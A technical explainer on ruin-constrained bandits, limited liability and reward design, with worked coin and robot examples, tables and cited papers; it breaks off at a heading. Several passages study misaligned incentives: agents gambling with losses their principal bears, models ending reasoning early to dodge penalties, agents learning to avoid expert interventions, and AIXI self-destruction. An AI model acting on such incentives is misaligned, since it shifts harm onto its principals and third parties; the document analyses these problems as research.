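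The player drops good arms too readily. In this example, there is a 51% chance that the best arm loses its 3 units, and a player who has dropped it can earn at most half as much per round for the rest of the game. A second algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, corrects this by giving every arm a new and larger share each time the total budget passes another milestone, so it takes more risks as its budget grows.

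In 200 simulated runs, a version of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best, went broke 30% of the time. UCB, the method behind UCB1, went broke 10% of the time. EXPLOIT-UCB, which applies UCB within the budget shares, went broke in 5.5% of runs (11), and the doubling version in 4.5% (9), a difference too small to show which survives more often. The doubling version clearly earned the most reward of all the methods. EXPLOIT-UCB earned only about as much as Thompson sampling despite going broke far less often, because the reward it gained by surviving was about equal to the reward it lost by giving up exploration.

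The ranking of the standard methods depends on the odds. In the earlier ten-arm simulation by Perotto and colleagues, Thompson sampling survived in 36% of runs and UCB1 in only 25%, which reverses the order here. UCB1 did no better than a player who always pulled the worst of the five arms with a positive average.

*Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (Manome, Shinohara and Chung, 2023) tested a harder search, in which one arm won 55% of the time and all the others 45%. There were 8, 32 or 128 arms, and the starting budget was 10 units per arm. Its modified UCB1 puts a weight of only 0.21 on exploration, a setting tuned on ordinary two-armed problems. Over 10,000 runs of 50,000 rounds, it had both the highest survival rate and the highest average budget for every number of arms. Thompson sampling, which usually performs well, had a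 low survival rate with 128 arms.

Manome and colleagues found no trade-off between survival and final budget because each pull in their setup wins or loses one unit. The arm with the best average is therefore also the safest, so once the player has found it, exploring less improves both. Riou and colleagues included pulls that leave the budget unchanged because these allow the safest arm and the most profitable arm to differ. When they differ, someone has to decide how much reward to give up for safety, and in some ruin-averse bandit algorithms this is a setting the designer chooses.

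EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more under some odds without earning less under others. The proof covers rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The algorithm needs to know the horizon in advance to set its milestones. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal for such rewards without knowing the horizon, since the right moment to stop playing safe depends on how many rounds are left. They also conjecture that their algorithm remains optimal for any rewards between −1 and 1. Neither the proof nor the conjectures cover an agent like the assistant, which can lose many times its budget in one round.

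## When does the agent gamble?

Limited liability gives the agent the most reason to gamble when its budget is small and few rounds remain, because it then has little to lose now or later. In Theorem 3, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a condition under which such an agent ranks actions only by their good outcomes.

### The condition in Theorem 3

Write $\hat R(a)$ for the risk-seeking figure of an action a, its expected reward with losses set to zero, and $\bar a$ for the action with the highest figure. For the assistant, that is the extreme answer, at 9.5 against 9 for the moderate one. (The figure is related to conditional value at risk, which in finance usually averages the outcomes beyond some bad cut-off. Here the cut-off is zero and the average covers the good side.)

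Let $p_a$ be the probability that action a causes no loss. At a low enough budget b, the agent prefers $\bar a$ to a if

$$\hat R(\bar a) - \hat R(a) \;\ge\; p_a\,\overline{v}_{t+1} \;-\; p_{\bar a}\,\underline{v}_{t+1} \;+\; b.$$

A budget is "low enough" if it is no larger than the smallest loss that any action can cause, which is 20 for the assistant, so any loss ruins the agent. The left side is the advantage of $\bar a$ in good outcomes. On the right, the two terms containing v are the most future reward that the agent could lose by gambling. As in Theorem 1, they assume the least favourable case, in which a successful gamble leads to the worst budget a survivor can have and the alternative leads to the best. The last term, b, is the most that the agent can lose in this round.

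When one round is left, there is no future reward, so the condition becomes $\hat R(\bar a) - \hat R(a) \ge b$. If $\hat R(\bar a)$ is strictly larger than $\hat R(a)$ for every other action $a$, this holds whenever the budget is small enough. So in every problem of this kind, the agent considers only the upside when it is close enough to both the end and ruin. This does no harm if $\bar a$ also has the highest expected reward, but the assistant's extreme answer does not have the highest expected reward.

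The theorem gives only a loose lower bound on the size of the corner. The extreme answer's figure beats the moderate answer's by 0.5, so in the last round the theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for budgets up to 0.5. The exact threshold is 50.

Most of the slack comes from one step of the proof. The agent loses b only when a gamble ends in ruin, so the expected loss from gambling is b multiplied by the extra probability of ruin. The proof replaces this extra probability with 1, its largest possible value. The assistant's extreme answer fails 5% of the time and the moderate answer 10%, so the extra probability is actually −0.05. Using that value, the condition becomes 0.5 ≥ −0.05b, which holds at every budget up to 20. Above 20, a failed moderate answer no longer ruins the assistant and the theorem does not apply, so establishing the rest of the range, up to 50, requires comparing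 the clipped rewards directly.

With two answers left, the theorem does not guarantee that the assistant will gamble. The last round is worth almost 9.5 at the lowest budgets and 7 at budgets above 50, so for the moderate answer the right-hand side is about 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.95 × 7 + b = 1.9 + b, while the left-hand side is still 0.5. Yet the assistant prefers the extreme answer at every budget below 40. This is consistent with the theorem, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the condition as sufficient, not necessary. Determining whether a particular agent will gamble therefore requires doing the backward induction.

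### Two coins

The assistant is an unclear example of gambling, because at low budgets its extreme answer is also less likely to end the conversation than its moderate one. A second example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, which they also tested on several language models, avoids this problem. The agent has a budget of 1 and picks one of two coins each round. The safe coin always pays 1. The risky coin pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so its true expected reward is zero. The safe coin is therefore better on average and can never ruin the agent.

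With one round left, the safe coin leaves the agent with 2. The risky coin leaves it with 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5, so the agent picks the risky coin.

The same comparison works for any budget b up to 10. The risky coin leaves (b + 10)/2 on average and the safe coin leaves b + 1, which are equal at b = 8. The excess loss gives the same threshold. Someone else bears a loss of 10 − b when the flip is lost, which happens half the time, so the agent avoids an average loss of (10 − b)/2. When b is below 8, this is more than the 1 it gives up by refusing the safe coin. Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent gambles up to a budget of 4 (5 − 1). Its proof uses 1 for the extra probability of ruin. Using the true value, 0.5, gives 4 ≥ 0.5b, and so the exact threshold of 8.

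For longer games, let $W_n(b)$ be the expected final budget of an agent that has b, has n rounds left and plays as well as possible. Each round, the agent takes the larger of two numbers:

- safe coin: $W_{n-1}(b+1)$
- risky coin: $\tfrac12 W_{n-1}(b+10) + \tfrac12 W_{n-1}(b-10)$, where the second term is zero if b is 10 or less.

In the one-round calculation, $W_1(b) = 5 + b/2$ for budgets from 1 to 8, and $W_1(b) = b + 1$ for budgets of 8 or more.

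With two rounds left and a budget of 1, the safe coin is worth $W_1(2) = 6$ and the risky coin is worth $\frac{1}{2}W_1(11) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot 12 = 6$, so the choice affects only the order in which the agent uses the two coins. Either way, it flips the risky coin once, takes the safe coin once, and ends with 12 or with nothing.

With three rounds left, the agent compares $W_2(2)$ with half of $W_2(11)$:

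- At a budget of 2 with two rounds left, the safe coin gives $W_1(3) = 6.5$ and the risky coin gives half of $W_1(12) = 13$, which is 6.5 again. So $W_2(2) = 6.5$.
- At a budget of 11 with two rounds left, the safe coin gives $W_1(12) = 13$. The risky coin gives half of $W_1(21) = 22$ plus half of $W_1(1) = 5.5$, which is 13.75. So $W_2(11) = 13.75$.

Starting with the risky coin is therefore worth 6.875, compared with 6.5 for the safe one. An agent that wins its first flip gambles again with a budget of 11, although 11 is enough to cover a loss of 10. If it loses, it returns to a budget of 1 with one round left, where the protection is worth the most.

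The calculation continues in the same way. With five rounds, for example, a first win leaves the agent with 11 and four rounds to play. If it then makes a second risky flip, three rounds remain, and it has either 21, which the safe coin turns into 24, or 1, which is worth 6.875. The average is 15.4375, and half of that is 7.719. The table gives the results for a starting budget of 1. In the middle columns, the agent plays as well as it can after its first choice.

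| Rounds left | Risky coin first | Safe coin first | Safe coin every round | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | Risky |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Tie |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 | 4 | Risky |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 5 | Tie |
| 5 | 7.719 | 7.625 | 6 | Risky |
| 6 | 8.063 | 8.063 | 7 | Tie |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 | Tie |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | Safe |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | Safe |

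An agent with a budget b of at most 10 and n rounds left ends with b + n if it always takes the safe coin. If it replaces one safe coin with a risky flip before its budget passes 10, it ends with b + n + 9 half the time and with nothing otherwise. The flip gives a higher expected final budget when (b + n + 9)/2 > b + n, which simplifies to b + n < 9. For a budget of 1, that means fewer than eight rounds. Taking the safe coin raises b by 1 and lowers n by 1, so the sum stays the same and a worthwhile flip is just as worthwhile next round. This is why the two coins so often tie as a first choice. The risky coin is strictly better as a first choice at three and five rounds because an early win leaves time for the second gamble at 11. With four or six rounds, the agent has a round to spare, so it can take the safe coin first without losing anything.

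With four rounds left, the two coins tie, so the agent can start with either, but its expected final budget of 7.25 depends on flipping the risky coin at some point. If it never did, it would end with 5.

### The capped loss

The best three-round plan is poor by any measure that counts losses in full. It ends in ruin 62.5% of the time, with a 50% chance on the first flip and another 12.5% on the third. Its true expected reward is 0.25, which comes entirely from the safe coin the agent takes in the last round if it has won twice. Three safe coins would earn 3 with no chance of ruin.

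The agent nevertheless counts an expected gain of 5.875 (6.875 minus the starting 1). This is 5.625 more than the expected gain with losses counted in full, since each ruin leaves 9 unpaid and 0.625 × 9 = 5.625. An agent that counted its losses in full under the same stopping rule would take the safe coin in every round, because the coin always gives a reward of 1 and no action has a higher expected reward. Wanting to survive cannot explain the gamble either, because this agent can escape its dangerous budget without risk. The assistant discussed earlier had no perfectly safe answer, so it took one large risk to escape.

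Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*. Their investor risks a fixed fraction of wealth each round and aims to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth, which makes the investor risk-averse in the ordinary sense. If wealth falls to a threshold, the investor must stop and ends with a fixed amount somewhat below it. Without the threshold, the best fraction to risk is the Kelly fraction, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In their main example, the Kelly fraction is 10%.

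They prove that the investor will risk more than the Kelly fraction only if a single loss can take wealth from above the threshold to below the fixed amount. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the fixed amount is 90. An investor with 105 who risks 22% would have about 82 after a loss but ends with 90, so stopping adds about 8. If wealth moves continuously, it always reaches the threshold at exactly 100, and stopping always costs the investor 10. Zhang and colleagues find that the investor then only becomes more cautious, however close the fixed amount is to the threshold. In the coin problem, the threshold and the amount left are both zero, so the agent loses nothing extra by stopping, and any excess loss gives it some incentive to gamble.

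People can also gamble near ruin when nobody else bears their losses. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts a classic result of Dubins and Savage about a gambler who wants to reach a target and has only unfavourable bets. His best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the target in one win if that is less. With 10 units, a target of 20 and a 45% chance of winning each bet, bold play succeeds 45% of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds about 12% of the time. He never stakes more than he has, so there is no excess loss. He gambles because any amount short of the target counts as failure. The agent with the two coins, by contrast, has no target and values each unit of its final budget equally.

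### More budget, more to lose

In the coin problem, an agent with a budget of 1 can expect to gain another 4.5 in the last round, while one with 8 or more can expect to gain 1. The assistant's last round showed the same pattern. Jarne Ornia and colleagues address this pattern in their Proposition 3.

According to the proposition, from some point in time until the end, an agent with a larger budget has a smaller expected further gain. The proof covers only the last round, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that whether the pattern starts earlier depends on the problem. In the coin example, the pattern already fails with two rounds left, when an agent with 10 can expect to gain 2 more but an agent with 11 can expect to gain 2.75. The extra unit lets the second agent lose a flip and still have 1 left to gamble with in the last round.

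### Deadlines and the cost of ruin

A low budget does not lead to gambling in every model of ruin. *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (Dutta, 1991) studies an agent who chooses both the average growth of its wealth and how much that growth varies, and who gets some immediate utility from each choice. Bankruptcy ends the process. If the utilities of growth and variance add together, then under some technical conditions a poorer agent chooses faster growth and less variance, giving up immediate utility to get away from bankruptcy. Theorem 1 predicts the same behaviour for long horizons. Dutta's agent has no deadline, so it always has future utility to lose, and its wealth moves continuously, so there is never an excess loss. The comparison is loose, though, because the agent's utility comes from the choices themselves and not from the change in wealth.

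A deadline doesn't always produce a final gamble either. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024) uses the same clipped rewards as Jarne Ornia and colleagues but subtracts a fixed penalty, λ, if the agent is ruined. Its simulations have eight arms, 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5. Over roughly the last 50 rounds, few rewards remain but the penalty for ruin is unchanged, so the agents turn to safer arms and their average budget levels off, which is the opposite of what Theorem 3 describes. In the coin problem with one round left, the penalty lowers the value of the risky coin from 5.5 to 5.5 − λ/2, and the agent switches to the safe coin once λ is above 7. The agent therefore gambles at the end only if ruin takes away no more than its budget, or not much more.

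With λ at zero, the agents in these simulations took risks that lowered their average final budget, the quantity they were trying to maximise. In one version of the method, raising λ from 0 to 100 increased the survival rate from 35% to 74% and the average final budget from 1.49 to 1.84. An added penalty could not raise the expected final budget of an agent that already maximised it exactly. But these agents have to estimate the odds from a few past rewards, and they value each arm as if they would pull it in every remaining round. So an agent that plans imperfectly may gamble more than its capped losses justify.

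### Budget and time together

The table below combines Theorem 3 with the results on caution. The threshold for a low budget depends on the problem and the time left. The "many rounds, low budget" entry assumes the agent has a reliably safe way to build up its budget.

| | Few rounds left | Many rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget | Gambles on the good outcomes (Theorem 3): extreme answer, risky coin | Puts survival first (Theorems 1 and 2): vague answer, safe coin |
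| High budget | Takes the highest expected reward (Lemma 1): moderate answer, safe coin | Takes the highest expected reward (Lemma 1): moderate answer, safe coin |

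## Why does it matter where zero lies on the reward scale?

In the coin problem, the agent gambled because it didn't bear its largest losses. Being stopped can also change an agent's best policy when it bears every loss in full. A stopped agent receives nothing, which counts as zero for every round it misses, so staying in the game is worthwhile only if those rounds would have earned more than zero. Whether they would depends partly on where the designer put zero on the reward scale.

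The position of zero makes no difference over a fixed number of rounds. Adding 5 to every reward in a ten-round game raises every policy's total by 50, so the best policy stays the best. But if the agent's actions affect how long it lasts, the constant adds more to the policies that keep it going longer.

### A robot with three options

Suppose a robot has up to 100 steps in each episode, which is one run of its task. It can walk to a goal in 30 steps, which earns 1 and ends the episode. It can stand idle for all 100 steps and earn nothing. Or it can crash on the first step, which costs 1 and ends the episode. The designer then adds a constant c to the reward for every step:

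| Constant c | Goal (30c + 1) | Idle (100c) | Crash (c − 1) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Goal |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | −0.9 | Idle |
| −0.1 | −2 | −10 | −1.1 | Crash |

The robot idles if c is above 1/70, or about 0.014, and crashes if c is below −2/29, or about −0.069. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a bonus of just over 0.001 per step would make it idle. The designer could undo the effect by adding c to the reward for each unused step as well, since every option would then gain 100c.

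The robot has no budget and no excess loss, so this effect is separate from limited liability. It can also occur in the budget model, where a bonus for each round played would raise the survival term in the agent's value equation, provided the bonus isn't added to the budget. With a budget of 1 and two rounds left, the safe and risky coins tied as first choices. Any such bonus makes the safe coin the better first choice, because an agent that flips the risky coin first has only a 50% chance of playing the second round. A similar charge for each round would favour the risky coin.

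### Death in AIXI

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer program could simulate. AIXI considers all such environments, gives the simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a generally intelligent agent.

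In each round, the agent acts and then receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward. AIXI's models of the environment are semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing another percept. If only two percepts are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that neither arrives. Martin and colleagues interpret this as the agent's probability of dying. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it cannot act again.

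They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state it can never leave, which gives zero reward forever. The model doesn't have to specify the zero, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the total.

The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows the true odds, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent does. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs assume that at least one action has a value other than zero. Suppose the designer moves the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. An agent that expected 0.9 a round now expects −0.1. Death is still worth zero, which was the worst possible outcome on the old scale and is the best on the new one.

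The theorems do not cover rewards of mixed sign or actions that carry only a risk of death. The robot's rewards are mixed, and its best option depends on the size of the constant as well as its sign. The reversal also depends on the reward for death staying at zero while the other rewards shift. If the designer models death as an explicit state and shifts its reward with the others, the agent's preferences stay the same.

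Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reversal as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable of it, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a significant design problem.

### Why survival looks like evidence of safety

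Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and its estimate is biased because it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose the true environment kills it with probability 0.1 in every round. AIXI also considers a safe twin of this environment, which scales up the percept probabilities to sum to 1. Only death would be evidence for the dangerous environment over the safe one. Each round that AIXI survives is 90% as likely in the dangerous environment as in the safe one, so the odds it gives the dangerous one fall by a tenth. After 50 rounds, they are about 0.5% of their initial value.

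Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise while AIXI is alive, and that its estimated chance of dying tends to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. An agent that faces a 10% risk in every round will almost certainly die long before that limit matters, but its confidence that it will survive grows from the first round. With positive rewards, AIXI may therefore take risks that AIμ would refuse.

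AIXI's confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues write that it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so its survival gives it no evidence about whether a jump would kill it.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Treating reward as zero after an episode ends also affects working systems. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations without being given a reward function. A second program, the discriminator, gives each of the agent's steps a score D between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour, and the training software converts this score into a reward. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always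 negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this choice can matter more than the demonstrations. In its small example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the positive formula, using base-10 logarithms, the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, the move to the goal about 0.48, and the step back, which the expert never makes, about zero. If each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the imitator's about 1.06. If the rewards stayed the same, an imitator that went back and forth forever would collect about 15.

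They then tested an untrained discriminator that gave every step a score of 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. On Hopper, a standard simulated locomotion task in which the agent earns more by lasting longer, it still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the expert.

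On robot-arm tasks where the goal was to finish quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so formulas that allow both positive and negative rewards give mostly negative ones, and agents often learn to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias.

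Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming that the reward is zero. If experts normally finish the task, the state after finishing also earns a reward, so the agent no longer gains by delaying. But according to the 2020 paper, this can fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

Designers of walking robots often use survival bias deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a constant reward for every step to discourage its robot from ending the episode early, which makes sense when staying upright is part of the task. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) makes every reward term non-negative because its training method scales down the reward when the robot breaks a safety constraint, which would scale down any penalties too. If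 a violation reduced the reward by 40%, a penalty of 0.5 for using too much power would shrink to 0.3. The reward for the task would shrink by the same proportion, so breaking the constraint benefits the robot only if the penalties outweigh that reward or the violation itself earns more.

Ending an episode can dominate training even when the designer attaches no reward to it. In one test in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an episode ended whenever an expert intervened, and interventions carried no reward or penalty. The agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's remedy is to treat an intervention as a truncation, which means the episode ends but the training algorithm still counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

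### Shaping terms at the end of an episode

Designers also use reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to find its goal. This can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm that rewarded riding towards a goal but didn't punish riding away from it. The simulated rider rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

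Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values a reward one step later. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a rider who returns to the same place loses as much potential as it gained on the way. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

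The guarantee depends on what happens at the end. When Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping terms over an episode of N steps, all the potentials in between cancelled:

$$\text{shaped total} = \text{true total} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy starts from the same state, so the last term cannot change their ranking. The potential of the final state can change it, because it depends on where the agent ends up. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99 and a starting potential of zero, the agent's total is 990 for the first and about 110 for the second, so it chooses the ending that gives no reward. If both endings have a potential of zero, the totals are 0 and 100, and the agent correctly chooses the second.

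The final potential therefore has to be zero, even if the episode ended only because time ran out. Without discounting, any constant works if it is the same for every ending. With discounting, a positive constant would reward the agent for finishing sooner. Some systems learn the potential from data, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the designer must then explicitly set the final potential to zero, since learning may not produce that value.

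The same rule makes the robot's step bonus harmless if the potential is 0.1 times the number of steps taken so far, and zero at the end. A robot that walks to the goal then receives 0.1 on each of its first 29 steps and loses 2.9 on the last one. An idle robot receives 9.9 in total and loses 9.9 at the end. The bonuses cancel for every option, so reaching the goal is again the best.

This cancellation can make individual rewards look wrong. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee and fails if it breaks a decoration. After it picks up the coffee, shaping gives it 1.0 for breaking a decoration but only 0.1 a step for waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is also worth 1.0 (0.1 ÷ 0.1). The two should be equal, since neither earns any true reward. Potential-based shaping preserves bad incentives as well as good ones, so it cannot by itself stop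 an agent from taking gambles whose losses it doesn't bear.

### Language models that stop early

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ends its own episode by producing a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that episode length is therefore an output of the policy. Developers often subtract reward for long answers or tool use to save computing time, and this penalty acts like the robot's negative constant.

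*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides how long another model should reason. If the controller is penalised only for going over budget, it can avoid the penalty by ending the reasoning on unsolved questions. The paper therefore adds a penalty for wrong answers given with budget remaining.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two reward schemes for a model that creates an image, checks it, and either edits it or declares it done. The first scheme deducted 0.5 for declaring a wrong image done and gave no bonus for declaring a correct one done, so stopping was worthwhile only if the model was certain. The second added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one, which lowered the required confidence to 50%. Accuracy fell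 from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were wrong images that the model had declared done. The paper compares one run of each scheme, so chance may explain part of the three-point drop.

A penalty can also discourage a model from gathering evidence. In *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about live video and can zoom in, look back or wait before it answers. The agent loses reward for the extra images it uses and earns a bonus when a tool makes the correct answer more likely. Without the bonus, one model's use of zoom fell from 12% of the time to zero, and its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 57.8%. A second model's use of zoom fell from 26% to 15%.

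Li and colleagues kept the charge in both versions, so their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Tool use can also fall for other reasons. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), it fell from about 20% to 2% under GRPO, a standard training method, while accuracy rose. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward has no effect. A charge per token does have an effect, because the answers differ in length.

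The training algorithm can favour longer or shorter answers even when the objective does not. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO, another standard method, to train a model on four maths problems. The model never solved them, so every answer earned a total reward of −0.5, given at the end, whatever its length. PPO averages its loss over the tokens in an answer, so the same penalty weighs less on each token of a longer one. With the usual settings, PPO therefore favours longer answers when the final reward is negative and shorter answers when it is positive.

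GRPO had the opposite effect on unsolvable problems. Every answer received the same reward, so only the penalty for departing from the original model still influenced training. Answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter ones incur less of this penalty.

Some fixes bring back the capped loss. *Long-MDR* (2026) gives its research agent a score for its answer, plus a bonus and minus penalties, and sets any negative total to zero. One penalty applies to failed runs that stop after very few tool calls. But a run with no score or bonus receives zero with or without the penalty, so the penalty affects only runs that earned a score or bonus.

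## When does this set the agent against its principal?

An agent that gambles near the end, or plays safe for many rounds, may be doing what its principal wants. Jarne Ornia and colleagues trace conflict between the two to "asymmetries in constraint exposure", meaning that ruin harms the principal either more or less than it harms the agent.

### When the two agree

Suppose a limited company has 1 in its account, and its owner lets an agent run it for one round before closing it. The agent chooses between the two coins from the earlier example. The owner receives whatever is left and does not have to pay the company's debts. The risky coin leaves more on average (5.5 against 2), so an owner who cares only about the average wants the agent to choose that coin, and the agent does.

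Over many rounds, the agent's gambles and its caution are also what the principal would choose if the principal is risk neutral, bears the same capped losses, cares about the same number of rounds and loses everything at ruin. The intended and induced objectives are then the same sum. A principal who is not risk neutral, and prefers a certain 2 to an even chance of 11, will object to the gamble, but would object to any agent that maximises average reward, with or without a survival constraint.

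Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, credits Wilson and Ross with the early result that a principal and an agent who share a risk can rank gambles in the same way if their preferences make linear sharing the best arrangement. Under linear sharing, each side's payoff changes by a fixed proportion of every gain and loss. A cap on one side's losses breaks this proportion only for losses that exceed the budget.

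Agreement between owner and agent does not protect anyone else. If the company loses the flip, its lender is short by 9. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, observe that limited liability "merely shifts" the basic risk. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes limited-liability entities for AI agents, named A-corps, whose human owners would be liable up to the value of their stake. This would cap an owner's losses much as the agent's are capped, which would remove most of the conflict between them but leave the excess loss with the people the agent harmed. The cap would not be absolute, because existing legal doctrines can hold owners liable beyond their stake.

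### Losses the agent does not count

The conflict over liability arises when the principal has to bear the excess loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define the principal's reward in a round as

$$R_p(b) = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } b = 0. \end{cases}$$

Neither the principal nor the agent collects anything after ruin, but the principal counts the full loss that causes it. The principal's expected total under any policy is therefore the agent's expected total minus the expected excess loss.

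In the last round, with a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, which is worth 4.5 to the principal on average. The moderate answer would have been worth 7, so the principal is 2.5 worse off. The assistant values the extreme answer at 9 and the moderate one at 8, a gain of 1, because it ignores an increase of 3.5 in the expected excess loss. The principal is 2.5 worse off at every budget below 50, even though the assistant gains almost nothing when the budget is close to 50.

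A principal could easily miss this loss. Over 20 last rounds, the extreme answer fails once on average, for a total of 90 (19 × 10 − 100), while the moderate answer fails twice, for a total of 140 (18 × 10 − 2 × 20). But a principal who sees only ten extreme answers has a 60% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 35% for ten moderate answers. If the principal compares ten of each, the extreme answers have the higher total about 39% of the time and tie about 21% of the time.

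In the coin example, when the budget is 1 and one round is left, the agent chooses the risky coin, which averages zero, over the safe coin, which pays 1. This costs the principal 1 on average and brings an even chance of a debt of 9. Over three rounds, the agent's plan earns 0.25 on average, which is 2.75 less than the 3 the principal would get from choosing the safe coin every time.

When more rounds remain, the principal also has a reason to avoid ruin, and the moderate answer is not always best. The table shows the best answers at a budget of 20. The principal's column was calculated by working backwards, with losses counted in full. The agent's last switching point is approximate.

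| Rounds still to come after this one | Best for the principal | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Moderate | Extreme |
| 8 to 10 | Extreme | Extreme |
| 11 to about 21 | Vague | Extreme |
| More than about 21 | Vague | Vague |

For the principal, switching from the moderate to the extreme answer loses 2.5 now but raises the chance of survival by five percentage points. This is worthwhile once the later rounds are worth more than 50 (2.5 ÷ 0.05), which takes eight rounds at about 7 each. Switching from the extreme to the vague answer loses 3.5 for another five points, which is worthwhile once the later rounds are worth more than 70. The agent calculates that this second switch loses 7.5, so it waits until the later rounds are worth 150 and becomes cautious about 11 rounds too late.

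Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer Theorem 3, their result on gambling, as proof that this kind of conflict occurs. It proves a conflict only if the action with the best upside is not also the principal's best. If the worst outcome were −40 instead of −100, the extreme answer would have a true expected reward of 7.5 (9.5 − 0.05 × 40) and would be best for both the agent and the principal in the last round, at every budget. The second row of the table shows that they can also agree on the extreme answer with the original rewards.

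A loss capped at the budget is a natural assumption for software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that human agents can face financial and criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. A human trader who empties a client's account may also lose a job and savings, and so has reason to care how large the debt is. A trading program loses only the account and its future rewards, unless the designer adds a further loss to its objective.

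The closest parallel in economics is Jensen and Meckling's account of debt. They argue that nobody lends $100,000,000 to a firm whose owner-manager has invested $10,000 because the owner would have a strong incentive to choose investments with very high payoffs and a very low chance of success. For example, a project with a 5% chance of returning ten times the money invested, and otherwise nothing, loses half the money on average. Ignoring interest, it would still give the owner an expected payoff of about $45 million.

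In this example, the owner is the agent and the lenders are the principal who bears the excess loss. But lenders know that the owner's interests differ from theirs, so they can refuse the loan or charge more for it. A principal who has given an agent exactly the right rewards has less reason to expect trouble.

### When the agent looks less far ahead

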